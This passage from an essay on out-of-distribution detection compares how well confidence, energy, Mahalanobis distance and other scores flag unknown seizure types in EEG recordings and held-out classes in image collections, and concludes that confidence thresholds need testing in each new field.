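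One study divided seizure recordings from 206 patients into 11,296 windows of 15 seconds. The four seizure types with at least 12 patients each were the known classes, and four rarer types were unknown. The researchers took a model pretrained on unlabelled EEG recordings and trained it further on three of the four common types at a time. The unknown inputs were the rare types in one test and the omitted common type in the other. Known seizures in the tests always came from patients whose recordings had not been used in training.

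The table gives the average AUROCs. GHOST and COSTARR are recent methods from Boult's group. GHOST corrects the logits using the typical range of each feature within a class, and COSTARR combines the features with the weights that the last layer applies to them.

| Score | Rare seizure types | Common type left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Maximum logit | 0.63 | 0.58 |
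| Energy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| GHOST | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| COSTARR | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The Mahalanobis distance had the highest average in the first test and the lowest in the second. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues do not claim a reliable ranking, since the gaps between the leading scores were about as large as the variation between repetitions. But every score clearly did badly. At the threshold where the system accepted 10% of the rare seizures, it accepted and correctly labelled only 26% of the known ones using the Mahalanobis distance and 13% using confidence.

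The classifier was weak, with an accuracy between 55% and 74% on three classes, so the result is unsurprising if detection follows accuracy. The labels may also be unreliable. Two of the common types are called "non-specific", which means that the recording did not contain enough evidence for a more exact diagnosis. A seizure in one of these known classes might really be of a rare type, so even a perfect detector could disagree with the labels.

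A new patient can also look like a new type of seizure. All seizures of the rare types came from patients who were not in the training data, so Bakhtiarvand and colleagues could check for this confusion only with the common types. Some held-out seizures of those types came from patients whose other seizures were in the training data. When they left out generalized non-specific seizures, energy had an AUROC of 0.60 for new patients and 0.51 for patients in the training data. When they left out focal non-specific seizures, it was 0.53 for both groups. Some of the apparent detection of new seizure types may therefore have been detection of new patients.

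The rejections were also very uneven across patients. In the test with a common seizure type left out, most patients had almost none of their unknown seizures rejected, while a few had many. A doctor could therefore learn little from an average rate about how the system would behave for the next patient.

The collections of Yang and colleagues include images closer to industrial and medical use, with better classifiers. In this table, the last two columns again give the share of known images a system rejects when it catches 95% of the images from held-out classes:

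| Known images | Accuracy on known classes | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 99.7% | 59% | 41% |
| Satellite pictures | 99% | 41% | 51% |
| Clothing | 98% | 76% | 75% |
| Waste for recycling | 90% | 73% | 58% |
| Kidney tissue | 79% | 84% | 91% |
| Rocks | 67% | 85% | 83% |

No system in the table could catch 95% of new classes without rejecting at least two fifths of the images it should accept, though 95% is a strict requirement and a recycling plant might settle for less. High accuracy seems to help but not to be sufficient. The two most accurate classifiers rejected the smallest shares of known images, which fits the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found. But the 98% accurate clothing classifier had to reject about as large a share as the waste classifier, which was 90% accurate.

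Some results are more encouraging. In the plankton study, confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on one collection. However, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical image classifiers in which no confidence score was best in every setting when the data shifted.

On this evidence, the critics are right that a threshold on predictions cannot be trusted in a new field without a test there, and I think the case against relying on confidence alone is strong. I think the case for replacing it with a particular feature-based score is weak, because the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better on colon tissue and waste, worse on kidney tissue, and indistinguishable from energy on rare seizures.

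For seizures, the most informative experiment would compare known and unknown types within the same patients. Only four patients in the collection had both, and Bakhtiarvand and colleagues excluded them to keep the two groups separate, so the experiment would need new recordings. In general, developers could fix a score and a threshold before a system goes into use. Experts could then label a random sample of all inputs, including those the system accepts, because a sample of only rejected inputs would miss the system's confident mistakes.
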